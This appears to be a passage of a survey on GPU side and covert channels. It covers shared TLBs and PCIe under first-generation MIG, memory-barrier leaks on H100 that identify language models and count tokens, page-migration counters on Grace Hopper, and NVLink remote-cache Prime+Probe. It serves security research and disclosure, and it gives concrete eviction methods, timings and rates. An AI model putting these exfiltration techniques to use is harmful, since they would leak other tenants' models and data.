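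Nuriyev and Kulp come closest to reconstructing arbitrary text. They trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of web text and tested it on new passages of 32 tokens. It was right 63.1% of the time when it considered each token separately and 91.2% when it used the whole passage. But they took no measurements from hardware. Their decoder received the experts chosen for every token in all 24 layers during prefill. For that stage, the attack on DeepSeek-V2 Lite yielded only totals for the whole prompt. Nuriyev and Kulp found that errors in the recorded choices lowered the decoder's accuracy.

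### Several users in one batch

When many users are waiting, a server usually groups their requests into a batch and produces one new token for each user in every decode step. This lets the GPU use each fetched weight several times, but it also mixes the users' traces.

Suppose a layer has 64 experts and each token uses six of them. If the tokens are unrelated and all experts are equally likely, the average number of experts in use grows quickly with the number of users:

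| Users in the batch | Experts used per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 8 | About 35 |
| 32 | About 61 |

With 32 users, nearly every expert is active in every step, so an attacker who can detect only whether an expert ran learns almost nothing. Even with eight users, the attacker can't tell which user's token needed which expert. The attacker has the same problem with sparse attention when users share the stored system prompt, because the pages that different users needed are seen together.

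Batching also makes answer lengths harder to estimate. Decoding continues after one user's answer ends if other users' answers are unfinished, and Wang and colleagues found that decoding takes longer per token as the batch grows. Nazaraliyev and colleagues assume a batch of one in their length estimates.

Chen and colleagues describe no test with several users in a batch. Ding and colleagues made the nearest measurement by running other copies of the same workload next to the victim. The share of experts that their TLB method identified fell from 94.3% to 85.1% with one competing workload, 78.5% with two and 68.3% with three. A fourth made no difference, because the GPU ran only three at once. These were separate processes, not users sharing a batch, so the experiment doesn't show how much a large batch would hide.

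An attacker whose own request is in the same batch as another user's may also be able to recover that user's tokens. *Quantamination* (2026) describes how to do this when the server rounds the whole batch's numbers with shared settings, because each user's tokens then slightly affect the others' results.

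## What does Multi-Instance GPU separate, and what did its first generation leave shared?

MIG gives each customer separate SMs, L2 slices and memory channels, which blocks most of the attacks described so far. But on the first GPUs with MIG, the A100 and A30, all instances shared the last-level TLB. In 2023, researchers used this TLB to send data from one instance to another on a commercial cloud. The instances also share the PCIe bus, which NVIDIA does not list among the parts that MIG divides.

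### How MIG divides a GPU

An administrator builds each instance from slices of the GPU. According to NVIDIA, the 40 GB version of the A100 has seven SM slices and eight memory slices. Each memory slice consists of 5 GB of memory and the L2 cache and memory controllers that serve it. An instance also gets its own ports on the crossbar, the network between the SMs and the L2 cache, and its own engines for copying data. Larger instances get video decoders too. These are four of the available sizes:

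| Instance | Share of SMs | Share of memory and L2 cache | Copy engines | Video decoders | Most per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.5gb | 1/7 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2g.10gb | 2/7 | 2/8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3g.20gb | 3/7 | 4/8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7g.40gb | All | All | 7 | 5 | 1 |

NVIDIA writes that each instance's processors have "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". It says each instance has its own crossbar ports, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and DRAM address buses. It also tells cloud providers that MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients".

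These promises apply only between instances. An administrator can split an instance further into compute instances, which have their own SMs but share the instance's L2 cache, memory and engines. Programs in one instance can also take turns or use MPS. Customers who share an instance may therefore be able to spy on each other with the methods from earlier sections.

MIG also removes some features that attackers have used. On the A100, programs in an instance can't read another GPU's memory over NVLink or use graphics interfaces such as Vulkan, which made the TLB attack on vGPU possible.

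### Why Prime+Probe fails on a divided L2 cache

An instance keeps its data in its own memory slices, so the data can only enter the L2 cache of those slices. An attacker and a victim in different instances therefore share no cache sets, so Prime+Probe can't work between them.

In the toy cache from the first section, suppose MIG gives sets 0 and 1 to the attacker and sets 2 and 3 to the victim. The attacker fills its two sets with four lines. The victim then reads the table entry for its secret digit. That entry goes into set 2 or 3, where it can displace only the victim's own data. When the attacker probes, both of its sets take 400 cycles whatever the digit is, so repeating the measurement doesn't help.

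Gu and colleagues checked this on an H100 with Invalidate+Compare, the timer-free form of Prime+Probe. They filled every L2 set in one instance while a program in another read and wrote memory, launched kernels or called other driver functions. In 1,000 repetitions of each test, that program displaced their lines only when it destroyed its CUDA context, which made the GPU empty the L2 cache of every instance. An attacker could learn from this that a program had probably ended, but not which addresses it had used.

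### Mapping the TLBs

NVIDIA had described how MIG divides the L2 cache and memory but had published nothing about the TLBs. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) worked out how the TLBs are built.

Timing was not precise enough, because on the A30 a read takes a similar time whichever TLB level holds the translation. The researchers instead relied on the fact that a GPU doesn't automatically update its TLBs when software changes a page table. Suppose virtual page V maps to physical page A, which holds a 1, while physical page B holds a 2:

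1. A kernel reads V and gets a 1. The TLB now stores the translation from V to A.
2. The kernel reads a chosen group of other pages, which may displace that translation.
3. The researchers change the page table so that V maps to B.
4. The kernel reads V again. If it gets a 1, the old translation was still in the TLB. If it gets a 2, the group had displaced it and the GPU had to look up the new one.

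Changing page tables requires control of the whole machine, but the researchers needed that control only to study the hardware. The attack works with ordinary user rights.

To count the entries in a TLB set, the researchers started with a group of pages large enough to displace V's translation. They removed pages one at a time and put a page back only if V's translation stayed in the TLB without it. In the last-level TLB of gaming cards, eight pages always remained, so each set had eight entries. On the A30 and A100, 16 remained.

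Further tests explained the difference. The last-level TLB of these two GPUs has two slices with 256 sets each, and every set still has eight entries. But each slice also has a victim buffer, which holds up to eight translations recently evicted from one set. When a translation is evicted from a different set, the GPU empties the buffer before storing it.

The researchers then repeated the tests inside MIG instances. They expected no change in the first two TLB levels, because each of those TLBs serves a pair or cluster of SMs, and each cluster belongs entirely to one instance. But the last level also had the same size and structure as before, even though the instance was only part of the GPU. Tests with two instances confirmed that programs in one could displace the other's translations.

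### A covert channel between instances

The covert channel uses the victim buffers. The receiver picks 11 pages whose translations all belong to one set in slice 0, and another 11 for a set in slice 1. It reads both groups in a loop. Each set has only eight entries, so by the time the receiver returns to a page, its translation has moved to the victim buffer. A read that finds it there takes 600 to 850 cycles. If the translation is gone, the GPU walks the page tables, and the read takes more than 1,250 cycles.

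The sender has two groups of 11 pages of its own, one for slice 0 and one for slice 1. To send a 0, it reads the slice 0 group once, which pushes the receiver's translations out of that slice's buffer. To send a 1, it does the same with the slice 1 group.

| Receiver's reads in slice 0 | Receiver's reads in slice 1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Fast | 0 |
| Fast | Slow | 1 |
| Fast | Fast | No bit |

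The sender and receiver don't have to agree on a set, because activity in any other set of the slice empties the buffer too.

The researchers first tested the channel on their own A30, divided into two instances. They then moved to Puzl Cloud, which rents out MIG instances, and managed to place three of their own accounts on one A100. The sender and receiver each had a quarter of the GPU, and the third account had half. In some tests, one account also trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network.

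| Test | Rate | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own A30 | 31.47 kbit/s | 0.21% |
| Cloud, no other work | 31.36 kbit/s | 0.23% |
| Cloud, third account trains a network | 31.30 kbit/s | 0.22% |
| Cloud, sender's account trains a network | 25.42 kbit/s | 0.47% |

Training on the third account made almost no difference, because ordinary programs rarely need the last-level TLB once they are running. With 2 MB pages, a cluster's second-level TLB covers 64 GB, and no instance in the study had more than 40 GB of memory.

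Training on the sender's account slowed the channel because the sender had to take turns with the training program. If the GPU switched programs partway through a bit, the receiver could miss that bit or count it twice. Even so, a sender hidden in machine-learning software could leak a 100 MB model in just under nine hours at this rate. Pausing between bits removed all errors in the other three tests but reduced the rate to about 17.5 kbit/s.

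### What the shared TLB reveals about a victim

Zhang and colleagues also tried a side channel, which they described as preliminary. They used Prime+Probe on the last-level TLB of an A30 while a victim in another instance started to train ResNet-50 in one of six machine-learning frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. The frameworks load models and data differently, which produced distinct patterns in the first 30 seconds. A classifier trained on 100 traces per framework identified all of them correctly. It also made no mistakes when the victim trained a different network or used different images.

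Gu and colleagues' experiment identified only the framework, although they describe the attack as a way to identify convolutional networks. They note that it works only while the victim is loading its model. This fits the covert-channel results, since a spy can measure little when a program hardly uses the last-level TLB.

A program in one instance can also use the shared last-level TLB to slow some programs in another. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that read data scattered over thousands of 64 KB pages, too many for its second-level TLB to cover. It took 6.34 seconds on its own and 8.11 seconds, or 28% longer, when a program in another instance kept clearing the last-level TLB. Most programs use larger pages and would slow down little.

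The researchers reported the shared TLB to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket but had not updated them by the time they published. Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA has mitigated the TLB side channel in Hopper, the next generation. They cite an NVIDIA white paper, Nertney (2023), *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, rather than a test of their own.

Dividing the TLB requires new hardware, so a change in Hopper doesn't protect customers on A100s and A30s. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote a program that monitors the last-level TLB for unusual activity and floods the victim buffers when it detects any. The program disrupted the covert channel without slowing other customers' workloads, but it has to occupy an instance that the operator could otherwise rent out.

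### Memory clock, media engines and PCIe

In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks outside the SMs and caches. They built five covert channels but tested only one of them, the PCIe channel, across MIG instances. The other four connected programs on an undivided GPU under MPS.

| Resource | Tested under | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory clock | MPS | 0.5 bit/s |
| Video encoder | MPS | 0.5 bit/s |
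| Video decoder | MPS | 2 bit/s |
| JPEG engine | MPS | 2 bit/s |
| PCIe bus | MIG | Up to 6.8 kbit/s |

The memory-clock channel ran on an RTX 3080, which doesn't support MIG. Its memory ran at 405 MHz when the GPU was idle, but any kernel, even an empty one, raised that to 9,251 MHz. The sender launched a chosen number of empty kernels one second apart, and the receiver measured how long the memory stayed at the high speed. At 0.5 bit/s, sending "cat" takes 42 seconds. Miao and colleagues argue that dividing the memory wouldn't stop this channel, because the parts would still share a clock. That is plausible, but they didn't test it under MIG.

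For the media engines, the receiver used NVIDIA's monitoring library, which lets ordinary users see how busy each engine is. The same readings revealed what victims were doing. Websites that autoplay videos keep the decoder busy in different patterns, and a classifier using five readings a second identified the site in 89.17% of visits to 40 such sites. Adding the memory-allocation method from 2018 raised this to 98.3%. On an A100, the JPEG engine was less busy when the victim trained a network with more layers, because deeper networks take longer to process each batch of images.

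These results don't show that media engines leak between MIG instances. Programs share the engines by design under MPS, whereas MIG assigns each of the A100's five video decoders to a particular instance. The A100's only JPEG engine belongs to a single instance or to none.

The PCIe result applies to MIG. Miao and colleagues divided an A100 into seven instances and timed copies from host memory to one of them. The copy time grew roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying data. Each instance has its own copy engine, but all the engines use the same bus, and MIG doesn't reserve a share of it for each instance.

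To send a 1, the sender copied 2 MB to its instance, and to send a 0 it waited. The receiver repeatedly copied 16 KB to its own instance and timed each copy. At 6.8 kbit/s, 3.3% of bits were wrong, which gives a channel capacity of about 5.4 kbit/s. This channel is much slower than the TLB channel but doesn't depend on a particular TLB design.

Miao and colleagues also used PCIe traffic to identify which of 12 language models a victim was running in another instance. They read the bus's throughput from the monitoring library every 20 milliseconds, and their classifier was right 93.75% of the time. However, the victim kept moving the model's weights between host memory and the GPU, although all 12 models, including BERT and GPT-2, would have fitted in the smallest instance. Operators do this when a model is too big to fit in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues note that a model that stays in GPU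 memory causes very little PCIe traffic, which makes this attack difficult.

### What counts as a flaw in MIG

Zhang and colleagues call the shared TLB a design flaw. NVIDIA's list of divided parts doesn't mention TLBs, but every memory access needs an address translation, so a customer could reasonably expect "the entire memory system" to include them. But NVIDIA's statement about separate paths doesn't cover the PCIe bus, which connects the GPU to the host. MIG can therefore divide the memory system exactly as NVIDIA describes and still leave the PCIe channel open.

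The broader promise that one client can't affect another's work is harder to defend, because a customer's copies slow down when a neighbour copies data. Giving each instance a fixed share of PCIe bandwidth would prevent this, but an instance then couldn't use bandwidth that the others left idle.

A signal that crosses between parts of a divided resource is a more direct failure of the design. The L2 flush when a program ends is a minor example, and Gu and colleagues found a more useful one on Hopper. On Grace Hopper, which combines a CPU and a GPU, Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that MIG instances share the counters used to decide when to move data into GPU memory. NVIDIA told them it did not consider the resulting leak a security issue.

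## Did the second generation of Multi-Instance GPU close the channels?

The second generation of MIG did not close the channels on the GPUs that researchers have tested. It arrived with the H100, the first Hopper GPU. NVIDIA says it no longer has the TLB leak, but in August 2026, Gu and colleagues published a channel between instances that runs through the L2 cache, even though MIG divides that cache among them. A program in one instance can use the channel to find out which language model is running in another and how many tokens it generates. In October 2026, Nazaraliyev and colleagues described two faster channels on Grace Hopper.

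### What a memory barrier does

A GPU doesn't always complete a thread's memory operations in the order the program lists them, because waiting for each one would be slow. This is usually harmless. But suppose a thread writes a result to memory and then sets a flag to 1 to show that the result is ready. If the flag write takes effect first, a thread on another SM may read the 1 and then read an old result. A memory barrier between the two writes prevents this by making the thread wait until its earlier memory operations have taken effect before it starts later ones.

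The narrowest barriers cover only the threads in one block, while wider ones cover the whole GPU or the whole system, including the CPU. Under MIG, a barrier should only need to cover one instance, because programs in different instances share no data. But on the GPUs that Gu and colleagues tested, the wider barriers affected every instance.

### Barriers that reach every instance

Gu and colleagues divided an H100 into instances. In one instance, a single thread counted through an empty loop while a program in another instance performed different activities. NVIDIA's profiler recorded the loop's requests to the L2 cache, which should have been few.

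Reads, writes and atomic operations in the other instance made no difference, even when they went to the L2 cache. But when the program launched kernels, or copied, filled or freed GPU memory, the number of requests recorded for the loop rose from about 2,000 to between 32,000 and 43,000. Creating and destroying CUDA contexts had a much smaller effect. Nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers, although the loop contained none.

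The researchers then replaced the other program with one that only executed barriers. Barriers limited to a block had no effect. With GPU-wide barriers, the profiler reported about 56,000 when 128 threads executed them and 194,000 when 512 did. Using 1,024 threads didn't raise the number further, probably because the hardware had reached its limit.

Gu and colleagues inferred from these counts that the driver issues barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, and that the GPU carries them out in the L2 slices of all instances. The number of barriers didn't depend on the number of threads in the kernel. A spy can therefore detect when a neighbour launches kernels, but not how many threads they have.

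### A delay of 11 cycles

The profiler normally requires administrator rights, so an attacker needs another way to detect the barriers. Gu and colleagues found that barriers from another instance slightly delayed reads, but only when the attacker had at least about 1,000 threads reading at once. The effect was largest with about 12,000 threads reading data from the L2 cache. While a program in the other instance launched kernels, an ordinary read took 0.6% longer on average. Individual measurements varied so much that slow reads overlapped with normal ones, so the difference was not useful.

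Another type of read gave a clearer signal. NVIDIA's compiler uses it for data that a program declares as atomic and for reads that skip the L1 cache, so any customer can include it in a kernel. These reads took 0.7% longer with kernel launches than without, or about 11 cycles out of nearly 1,600. The delay was so steady that the two sets of measurements were clearly separate.

NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* promises predictable speed even when other users overload their own caches and memory. MIG can come close to keeping this promise and still leak information, because a delay of less than 1%, which a customer would hardly notice, can be useful to an attacker if it is consistent enough.

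### Sending data between instances

The sender in the covert channel launches kernels repeatedly to send a 1 and waits to send a 0, while the receiver repeatedly times many parallel reads in its own instance. Gu and colleagues measured a peak channel capacity of 1.57 kbit/s on the H100. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take about 0.16 seconds and sending a 100 MB model would take almost six days. The TLB channel on the first generation could send the same model in under nine hours, even when the sender was also training a network.

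Other customers add noise, because the receiver can't tell which instance a barrier came from. One other program launching 1,000 kernels a second reduced the channel's capacity to 1.30 kbit/s. Two programs each launching 3,000 a second reduced it to 0.77 kbit/s, about half the peak.

The channel also worked on an H200, a later Hopper GPU. The results did not vary across NVIDIA drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025, or across CUDA versions.

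### Which model, and how long an answer?

The same measurements can reveal what an ordinary victim is doing, because many programs launch kernels constantly. In one test, GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 kernels and copied memory 905 times to answer a single prompt. It rarely did anything else that triggers barriers. Some kernels take longer than others, so the gaps between launches form a pattern that depends on the model.

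Gu and colleagues tried to identify 20 language models, including Llama-3.2 1B and Flan-T5-Base. They recorded 300 traces of each model with varying prompts, measuring every 0.2 ms for three seconds. A classifier identified the models with an average F1 score of 94.28%, compared with about 5% for guessing. All the models were small enough to finish a response within three seconds.

The spy could also tell prefill from decode. Prefill kernels take longer, so launches are further apart and the signal is weaker than in decode, when the model launches many short kernels. The duration of the stronger signal reveals how many tokens the model generated. With GPT-Neo 1.3B, an answer of 31 tokens took about 1.8 seconds to decode, or roughly 0.06 seconds per token. At one measurement every 0.2 ms, the spy gets about 300 measurements per token, more than enough to detect a difference of one token. For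 answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the researchers got the exact number right 97.4% of the time.

Prompt length was harder to infer. It worked for GPT-Neo 1.3B, but the prefill phase of Llama-3.2 1B was too short to measure well.

These results assume that the victim handles one request at a time. If it processes several together, the signal drops each time an answer ends, so the spy can see the answers' lengths but can't reliably match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that customers who rent a small part of a GPU are likely to run one request at a time, while busy services use larger systems without MIG. That is plausible, but they didn't survey how customers use MIG.

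The method also applies to workloads other than language models. When the victim ran breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of linked points, the launch pattern depended on the network. A classifier told five social networks apart with an F1 score of 98.4%. In object-detection models, the number of objects in an image affects the launch pattern.

### Ampere GPUs and possible defences

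Instances on the first-generation A30 and A100 can also detect each other's barriers, so a sender can still use the covert channel by executing barriers directly or calling memory functions. But launching a kernel on these GPUs doesn't trigger barriers that other instances can detect, so the side-channel attacks don't work. In this respect, the second generation of MIG leaks more than the first. A victim that keeps copying memory, perhaps because its model is too big for its instance, might still be exposed on Ampere.

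Gu and colleagues propose two defences for victims:

- **Random barriers.** The victim rents a second instance and runs a program there that executes barriers at random times. This costs an extra instance. The victim could also add barriers to its main program, but they slow down memory operations within the same instance far more than in other instances.
- **Fewer kernels.** The victim merges its code into fewer, longer kernels, so the spy sees fewer launches. This takes a lot of programming work. It is especially difficult when the program depends on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries, which use many short kernels.

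The researchers report no measurements of how well either defence works. In the noise tests, the covert channel kept half its capacity despite about 6,000 kernel launches a second in other instances, so random barriers would probably have to be frequent to hide much.

### Counters that decide when memory moves

Grace Hopper joins a 72-core CPU to a Hopper GPU through a fast version of NVLink, which lets GPU programs read the CPU's memory directly. Reading it is slower than reading the GPU's own memory, so the GPU counts how often programs access each 2 MB region of CPU memory. When a count reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver, which moves the most recently accessed 64 KB page of that region into GPU memory.

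The GPU has too few counters to cover all the CPU's memory at once. To find out how many it has, Nazaraliyev and colleagues had a program access one page 254 times, then many other pages, then the first page twice more. If the driver moved the first page, the GPU had kept its counter. Once the program had accessed about 360 to 380 other pages, the GPU had usually dropped it. The result was the same when a program in another MIG instance accessed the other pages, so the instances share one pool of counters.

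More detailed tests found 256 counters in eight sets of 32. As in a cache, the physical address determines the set, and a new region takes over an old region's counter when the set is full. Pages at random addresses don't fill the sets evenly, which explains why it took more than 256 pages to reliably displace a particular counter.

These tests required a modified driver because a page normally gets a new physical address when it returns to CPU memory. The attacks themselves need only ordinary user rights.

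### Sending a bit by displacing a counter

The covert channel works like Prime+Probe, but the programs compete for counters instead of cache lines:

1. The receiver accesses one of its pages almost 256 times, then pauses.
2. To send a 1, the sender accesses enough pages in the same set to displace the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver makes the remaining accesses. If its counter is still there, the count reaches 256 and the driver moves the page. If the sender displaced the counter, the count has started again and the page stays where it is.
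4. The receiver times another read. A fast read means that the page is now in GPU memory, so the bit is a 0. A slow read means a 1.

The receiver then switches to another page, because a page that has already moved can't give the same signal again. It also skips every second page, because otherwise the driver would start moving neighbouring pages in advance. Each bit therefore uses up 128 KB of CPU memory, or about 1.1 GB per second at 8,500 bit/s.

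Neither program has access to physical addresses, so it can't determine which pages belong to which set. The programs work around this by requesting memory in blocks of 512 MB. Each block contains 256 regions of 2 MB, spread over all eight sets in the same way. The sender and receiver must still agree on a set, unless the sender uses all eight at once.

The channel carried 8,500 bit/s with 1.5% errors using one set, and 15,500 bit/s with about 5% errors using two. The rate didn't quite double because the receiver's page moves then had to wait for one another in the driver. These are raw rates, since the sender transmitted random bits with no error-correcting code. The table gives the corresponding capacities and those of a second channel that relies on delays in the driver.

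| Channel | Raw rate | Error rate | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters, one set | 8.5 kbit/s | 1.5% | About 7.5 kbit/s |
| Counters, two sets | 15.5 kbit/s | About 5% | About 11.1 kbit/s |
| Driver delays | 8.1 kbit/s | 4% | About 6.1 kbit/s |

The capacities are approximate because Nazaraliyev and colleagues counted missing and extra bits as errors, but the capacity formula covers only bits that arrive with the wrong value. Even so, the counter channel is clearly faster, with roughly five to seven times the capacity of the barrier channel.

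### Delays in a driver that all tenants share

The second channel exists because the customers' programs share a driver. On Grace Hopper, each customer can have a container with its own MIG instance, but all the containers use the driver on the host. vGPU would give each customer a separate guest driver, but NVIDIA doesn't support it on Arm processors such as Grace.

When a counter reaches 256, the driver puts the page's migration request in the same queue as its work on page faults, which occur when a program accesses memory that the GPU can't currently reach. The driver may also have to wait for locks that other memory operations hold. The receiver measures the delay by counting how many more times it accesses the page before the page moves, usually 20 to 30.

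A sender can lengthen this delay by making the driver move the sender's pages at the same time. But the sender can't control the amount of contention well, and only about half of the test runs transmitted the message successfully. The capacity in the table applies to the successful runs.

### What the delays reveal

A spy can also keep triggering page moves and record how long each one takes. Programs call the driver when they start, allocate memory, launch kernels and exit, and different programs do so in different patterns. Nazaraliyev and colleagues collected 100 traces of each program and got these results with their best classifiers:

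| Victim's program | Candidates | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 20 | 93.7% |
| NVIDIA's sample CUDA programs | 25 | 93.6% |
| CPU benchmarks | 25 | 89.0% |

The CPU result matters most for customers who share a server, because the victim doesn't have to use the GPU. The researchers attribute the delays to a lock that the driver needs before it can read a process's memory map. A CPU program may hold this lock when it allocates or frees a lot of memory. But in Linux, each process has its own lock, so this doesn't explain how a victim can delay page moves for a spy in another process. The cause may be contention elsewhere in the driver or operating system.

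For the language models, the researchers also tested whether an attacker could use a classifier trained on a different machine. They trained one on a Grace Hopper system at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on a Grace Hopper system at Lambda, a cloud company, with a different driver and CUDA version. Accuracy was 72%, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. This classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, so a spy who arrived after loading would miss it. The barrier attack doesn't have this limitation because a model launches kernels for every request.

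Nazaraliyev and colleagues also estimated how many tokens Google's Gemma 3 1B processed, counting both prompt and answer. They looked for the pattern of driver activity that marked the end of a response and estimated the total from its position in the trace. The average error was 4.6 tokens across 20 prompts with totals between 23 and 146 tokens, which was accurate enough to tell short answers from long ones. The barrier attack was more precise, but it used a different model and GPU.

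The traces in this experiment included the start of the victim's GPU process. A server that keeps its model loaded between requests might not produce such clear signs of where a response begins and ends. The test traces also appear to come from the same prompts as the training traces, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on new prompts.

The counters can also serve as a side channel. By checking which sets a victim used, the spy distinguished ten benchmark programs with an F1 score of 94.5%. However, the researchers had to modify these programs to keep their data in CPU memory, because the counters don't track a program that keeps all its data in GPU memory.

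A more precise attack may be possible, because the counters keep their values after a program ends, as long as another program is still using the GPU. In one test, a program accessed a page 128 times and exited. When it ran again, another 128 accesses moved the page. If an attacker and a victim had pages in the same 2 MB region, the attacker could bring the counter close to 256, let the victim run, and then count how many more accesses it needs to move its own page. Nazaraliyev and colleagues write that this could reveal how many accesses the victim made to within 5%, but they leave such attacks to future work.

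### Page faults and separate vGPUs

To close both channels, NVIDIA would have to give each instance its own counters and keep one customer's driver requests from delaying another's. Separate guest drivers under vGPU might help with the delays if NVIDIA supported them on Grace Hopper. But the guest drivers would still depend on vGPU software on the host, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn that the delays might move there.

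*MIGraine* (2026), by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, describes an attack that uses contention over page faults to spy across MIG instances. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, the leak persists even when the instances belong to separate vGPUs. Separate guest drivers therefore don't guarantee that one customer's memory activity stays hidden from another.

### NVIDIA's responses and the position on Blackwell

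NVIDIA treated the barrier and page-migration findings differently. Gu and colleagues reported the barrier channel on June 30, 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged it, asked in July for a three-month embargo, and lifted the embargo on October 13. It gave the researchers no details of any plan to fix Hopper GPUs, but said that Blackwell, the next generation, has stronger isolation between instances, which lowers the attack's signal-to-noise ratio.

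NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't treat the Grace Hopper channels as a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attacks don't require a shared NVLink connection, and that on systems with several Grace Hopper modules, customers can still affect one another through the driver.

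The researchers' reply about NVLink is convincing because the contention they measured is in the counters and the driver. NVIDIA has a better case when it argues that the side channels leak only coarse information, since they revealed the name of a program or an approximate number of tokens. But this argument doesn't apply to the covert channels, where the sender can choose to leak anything it can read, including an encryption key.

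Gu and colleagues also contacted AMD, whose MI300X GPU can be divided in a similar way, but they had no AMD GPU to test. AMD investigated the attack on its own hardware and said it planned to advise customers to keep following established practices against side channels.

NVIDIA advertises secure isolation between instances on Hopper and Blackwell when MIG is combined with confidential computing. Gu and colleagues tested MIG alone because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combined the two features. They didn't test Blackwell, and the evidence for its stronger isolation is NVIDIA's own statement. A weaker signal makes the attack harder but may not stop it, because an attacker can average more measurements. If the signal were half as strong and the noise were random, the attacker would need about four times as many measurements for the same accuracy. The extra measurements would slow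 a covert channel and might prevent a spy from distinguishing kernel launches that are close together.

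## Can a program spy on another GPU through NVLink?

A program on one GPU can spy on another through NVLink, at least on the Pascal and Volta GPUs that researchers have tested. It can run Prime+Probe on the other GPU's L2 cache, time its own transfers as they compete with the victim's on the link, or read counters that record the link's traffic. The cache attack reveals how the victim uses memory on its own GPU, which the other two can't do because they only observe traffic between GPUs. In 2025, researchers found that the link counters leaked information even between virtual machines on Google Cloud.

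### How one GPU reads another's memory

NVIDIA's DGX-1 is a server with eight GPUs. In the Pascal version, each P100 GPU can move 160 GB/s over NVLink, counting both directions, about five times the speed of PCIe. NVLink connects each GPU directly to only some of the others. If a program requests direct access between two GPUs that have no link, CUDA returns an error.

A program can use another GPU's memory by reserving space there and switching on direct access between that GPU and its own. A kernel running on its own GPU can then read that memory with ordinary read instructions. Each request crosses NVLink to the other GPU, and the data comes back the same way. The program needs no administrator rights and doesn't have to run a kernel on the other GPU.

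The attack depends on which GPU caches the data. If the reading GPU kept a copy in its own L2 cache, the spy's reads would never disturb the other GPU's cache. *Spy in the GPU-box* tested this by timing reads on a DGX-1. The times fell into four groups, from just over 200 cycles to more than 850. From fastest to slowest, these were local L2 hits, local L2 misses, remote hits and remote misses. Repeated reads of remote data were faster than first reads, so some cache held the data. But they were slower than any local read, so that cache was on the remote GPU.

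The researchers think NVIDIA chose this design to avoid having copies of the same data in several L2 caches, which the hardware would have to keep consistent. The design also lets a program on one GPU evict another GPU's cache lines.

Each GPU, by contrast, evidently keeps its own address translations in its TLBs. The researchers had one GPU read a page in another GPU's memory, then had a third GPU read the same page. The third GPU's initial read was about as slow as the first GPU's. A spy therefore can't use NVLink to attack the victim's TLB.

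### Prime+Probe from a distance

The spy first must work out which of its addresses compete for the same cache set. The P100's L2 cache holds 4 MB in 2,048 sets, each with 16 lines of 128 bytes, and a new line replaces the one that has gone unused longest. Because this replacement pattern is regular, the researchers could find groups of 16 conflicting addresses by timing alone.

Two of the spy's address groups may belong to the same set. Probing one would then displace the other, and the resulting misses would look like the victim's activity. To check for this, the researchers read addresses from both groups together. If more than 16 addresses caused misses, the groups shared a set, and the researchers discarded one group.

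The groups of conflicting addresses usually still worked after a restart. This surprised the researchers, because a program's physical addresses are likely to change between runs. They suspect that the system allocates large buffers in contiguous physical memory, which would keep the groups intact even if the whole buffer moved. An attacker can therefore do most of the mapping once and check it before each attack.

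Spying from a second GPU has two advantages. The spy can keep probing while the victim computes, whereas under ordinary time slicing on a single GPU it can probe only between the victim's turns. It also stores its measurements on its own GPU, so they don't displace anything in the cache it is watching.

However, the spy must be able to reserve memory on the victim's GPU. A cloud company that gives each customer a virtual machine with access only to that customer's GPUs would normally prevent this. The attack is better suited to servers where every user's programs can access all the GPUs, as on some shared research machines.

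The researchers argue that MIG can't help because it separates programs inside one GPU and didn't support multi-GPU work. Turning it on would in fact block this route on an A100, but only by removing the direct access between GPUs that large training jobs need. The researchers rejected a general ban on remote memory for the same reason.

### A covert channel through the remote cache

For the covert channel, the sender ran on one GPU and the receiver on another, and both kept their data on the sender's GPU. Each program had identified its own groups of conflicting addresses, but these still had to be matched with the other program's groups. To find a match, each program read one of its groups hundreds of thousands of times while the other did the same. If the reads slowed down, the two groups shared a cache set.

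They then sent data as follows:

1. The receiver fills the set with its own lines by reading them over NVLink.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads its group and displaces those lines. To send a 0, it does arithmetic that leaves the cache alone.
3. The receiver reads its lines again. A read takes about 950 cycles after a 1 and 630 after a 0.

The researchers kept the programs in step without having them exchange signals, by adjusting the sender's pace until the receiver read the message correctly. With four sets in use at once, they reported a rate of 3.95 megabytes per second with 1.3% of bits wrong, averaged over 1,000 runs. More sets made the channel faster but raised the error rate, because the programs' reads interfered with each other.

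The reported rate of 3.95 megabytes per second is hard to reconcile with the read times. It equals 31.6 Mbit/s, or 7.9 Mbit/s through each of the four sets. At the P100's top clock speed of about 1.48 GHz, this leaves 187 cycles per bit, but a single remote read takes at least 630 cycles. The receiver would have to overlap reads for several bits, but the paper describes a chain in which each read waits for the one before. A rate of 3.95 megabits per second would leave about 1,500 cycles per bit, which fits the timings much better. The true rate may therefore be an eighth of the reported one. That would still be more than 50 times the fastest reported rate for a channel that measures congestion on the link.

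### What the remote cache revealed about a victim

The researchers also used the method to identify programs on another GPU. The spy program monitored 256 cache sets, and the researchers plotted each trace as an image, with time on one axis, cache sets on the other and a dot for every miss. The victim ran one of six programs from NVIDIA's CUDA samples, such as matrix multiplication, a histogram or an option-pricing formula.

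An image classifier trained on 150 traces per program matched 99.91% of 7,200 new traces to the right program, compared with about 17% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the six programs are short and use memory in very different ways, and nothing else was running on the server. Still, the classifier needed few training examples, which shows that the traces were stable.

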